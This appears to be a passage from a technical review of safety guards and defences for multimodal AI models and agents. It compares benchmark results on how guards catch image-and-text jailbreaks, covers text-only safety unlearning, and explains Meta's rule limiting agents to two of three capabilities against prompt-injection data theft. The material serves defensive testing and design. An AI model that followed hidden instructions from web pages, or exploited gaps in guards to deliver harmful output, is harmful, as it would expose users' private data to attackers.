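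In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built such a guard for text, images, video and audio. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts all four, on more than 210,000 examples. Each example had a label (safe or unsafe), the kind of violation, and an explanation written by a larger model. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a guard catches most harmful inputs and most of its alarms are correct.

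| Input | Original model | Trained on labels alone | OmniGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67 | 76 | 77 |
| Images | 56 | 74 | 75 |
| Video | 66 | 80 | 81 |
| Audio | 55 | 64 | 66 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels. The explanations added one or two points and made the guard slower, because it has to write an explanation for each decision.

Zhu and colleagues also left each modality out of the training data in turn. On average, the guard was right 84% of the time on modalities in its training data and 81% on the one left out. This suggests that a guard can handle a new kind of input fairly well before anyone has collected safety data for it. But most of the training examples and all the tests in this experiment used familiar kinds of harm, so the results are weak evidence of how well a guard would catch harm that arises only from a mixture.

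In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models as guards, using the cases from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* in which a harmless picture and harmless text combine into something dangerous. They also measured false alarms on ordinary questions about pictures, and on harmless pictures paired with instructions worded like those in known attacks.

| Guard | Dangerous combinations caught | Ordinary picture questions flagged | Harmless pictures with suspicious wording flagged |
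|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29% | 3% | 45% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |

OmniGuard rarely interfered with harmless requests, but it missed 92% of the dangerous combinations and did worse than the model it was built from. It may have learned in training to look for openly harmful content. GuardReasoner-Omni, built from the same model, caught far more of the dangerous combinations but flagged a fifth of ordinary picture questions. Yet *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average score of 92% on harmful image requests, so such an average is a poor measure of usefulness.

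The two studies of OmniGuard also report different results on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is mostly in the picture. Zhu and colleagues report that OmniGuard beat the original model, while Wang and colleagues found that OmniGuard caught 35% of the requests and the original model caught 65%. Wang and colleagues used their own list of risk categories, and a guard trained on one set of instructions may do worse with another.

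A guard doesn't remove any combinations from the test plan, because it is a learned model with its own safety gaps. Testers need to check it on every combination the chat model can receive, including harmless ones. These tests need fairly few resources because a guard's output is only "safe" or "unsafe", so testers can compare it with the known answer and don't need another model to judge a long response.

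### Safety training in text alone

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by making the language model safer. In many models that accept pictures, a separate component translates each picture into the internal form that the language model uses for words. If every type of input reaches the language model in that form, teaching it to avoid harmful answers might work for all of them.

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) tried this on two small models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using unlearning, a kind of training that makes chosen outputs less likely. The training lowered the probability of harmful answers, raised the probability of refusals, and kept answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones. All the training examples were text, and the components that process pictures didn't change.

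The success rate of one set of image-and-text attacks fell from 76% to 8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 55% to 2% for LLaVA-1.6. On another set, it fell from about 40% to 2% for both models. Training took just over two hours, compared with about 14 for training on images and text.

Unlearning with pictures worked less well, leaving LLaVA-1.5 with rates of 28% and 21% on the two sets. But those training pictures all came from one small collection of harmful phrases drawn as images. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on a broader collection of pictures and text, the rates fell to 8% and 7%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than its modality.

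The models remained as accurate as before on questions about pictures, but their answers to ordinary text questions scored lower with a model that predicts which answers people prefer. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, while LLaVA-1.6's fell much less. Neither measure shows how often the models began to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

The result hasn't carried over well to models with more inputs. In Omni-SafetyBench's repair experiments, text-only training closed at most about a quarter of the gap on requests that used three inputs. Text-only training also doesn't shorten the test plan, because every combination still reaches the model. Like any retraining, it requires running the whole plan again.

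### At most two of three risky capabilities

Isolation is most convincing when ordinary software enforces it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three-capability condition for data theft into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three capabilities in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
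- It can use sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The last item covers more than sending data, because an attacker might also want the agent to delete files or make a purchase. Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email, where each way of following the rule makes the assistant less useful to that person.

| Capability removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
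|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Help with their own mail |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted people, or waits for approval | Automatic replies to everyone else |

An agent that needs all three capabilities must have a person approve its actions or use another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that people may approve an action without reading the warning.

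An agent can also change capabilities partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the web, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because a hidden instruction from a web page may still be in the conversation and could take effect as soon as communication was restored.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and the coding assistant's password leak was one. Permissions therefore need to be narrow even when an agent has only two capabilities. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

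Of the four designs, this one removes the most from the test plan. Three capabilities that can each be on or off have eight configurations, and the rule forbids only the one with all three on, which a pairwise test set can miss. With more tools, the rule removes a larger share of the configurations. Suppose three tools read outside content, three read private data, and four send messages or change something. Of the 1,024 ways to switch these ten tools on and off, 735 include at least one tool of each kind, so the rule leaves 289.

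Any two of the ten tools can still be on together, so testers have to cover every pair. They can no longer do this with a test that turns on all ten tools, as the earlier 15-test design does for typed English. Each new test has fewer tools on, so the plan may need more tests.

Testers also have to check that the limit holds. Kästner and colleagues suggest giving each WordPress plugin a test that should pass whatever other plugins are installed. An agent's developers could write a similar test that fails if the agent can send a message after reading both private data and a stranger's text. A script can run this test without a language model by attempting the forbidden call after each permitted sequence of steps in a short list. It gives the same result each time, and developers can rerun it whenever they add a tool.
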